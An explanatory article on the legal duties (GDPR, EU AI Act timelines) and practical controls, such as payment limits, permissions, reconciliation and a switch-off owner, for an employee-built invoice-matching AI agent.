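An organisation keeps its legal duties when an employee builds the agent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it is normally responsible for personal data that its staff handle in their work, including through an agent. It must keep the data secure and, if a breach puts people at risk, notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on what the agent does. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not matching invoices. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the workers it affects. A recruiter who turns a general-purpose model into a ranking agent could also make the employer the system's "provider" in law. Providers have much heavier duties, including risk management and technical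 documentation.

These high-risk duties were originally due to start under the Act on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so employers need to confirm which date applies. The duty to give staff who work with AI enough understanding of it began on 2 February 2025, though the Commission proposed softening that duty too. A separate rule requires that, from 2 August 2026, people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and it may cover an agent that writes to suppliers by itself.

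### The invoice agent with controls

Suppose the clerk's instructions contain ten faults. One reviewer who finds 63% of them would miss about four, and a group of three that finds 83% would miss about two. These rates come from Panko's experiment with spreadsheets, and nobody has measured them for agent instructions. Reviewers could well do worse on the clerk's instructions, since a missing rule, such as the one on part-deliveries, is harder to spot than a wrong one.

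Other controls have to limit the damage from errors that reviewers miss. The agent doesn't pay suppliers itself, but the firm pays the amounts recorded as owed in the ledger, so the limits belong in the payment system. The system might hold any invoice over £1,000 until a person approves it. Smaller errors could still add up, since 400 wrong payments of £900 would come to £360,000. A second limit of £15,000 a week on all payments made without approval would cap the loss from any fault, including one nobody had foreseen.

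| Control | Setting for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Its own login; it can add ledger entries but not alter old ones or close orders |
| Email | It sends standard confirmations; the clerk sends all disputes |
| Undoing mistakes | The log records each invoice, the matching order and the entry made |
| Reconciliation | Someone compares the ledger with warehouse delivery records and suppliers' monthly statements |
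| Ownership | The clerk is the named owner; a colleague can switch the agent off and has practised doing so |

In the 100-chair case, the agent could no longer close the order after the first 60 arrived. If it still disputed the final £3,200 bill, the clerk would see its email before the supplier did. A payment limit wouldn't help here, because the mistake is a refusal to pay. If the clerk sent the email without reading it properly, the supplier's next statement would show £3,200 that was missing from the ledger. Delivery records matter too, because a dishonest supplier's statement would match its own false invoice.

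These controls take time, but less than the agent saves. If 60 of the 400 monthly invoices need approval at three minutes each, and reconciliation takes another two hours, the controls take five hours a month. The clerk used to spend about 65 hours a month on invoices. The controls would take much more time if the firm required approval for every invoice and took six weeks to review each change to the instructions. The clerk might then run the agent from a personal account, where the firm could neither see its log nor switch it off.
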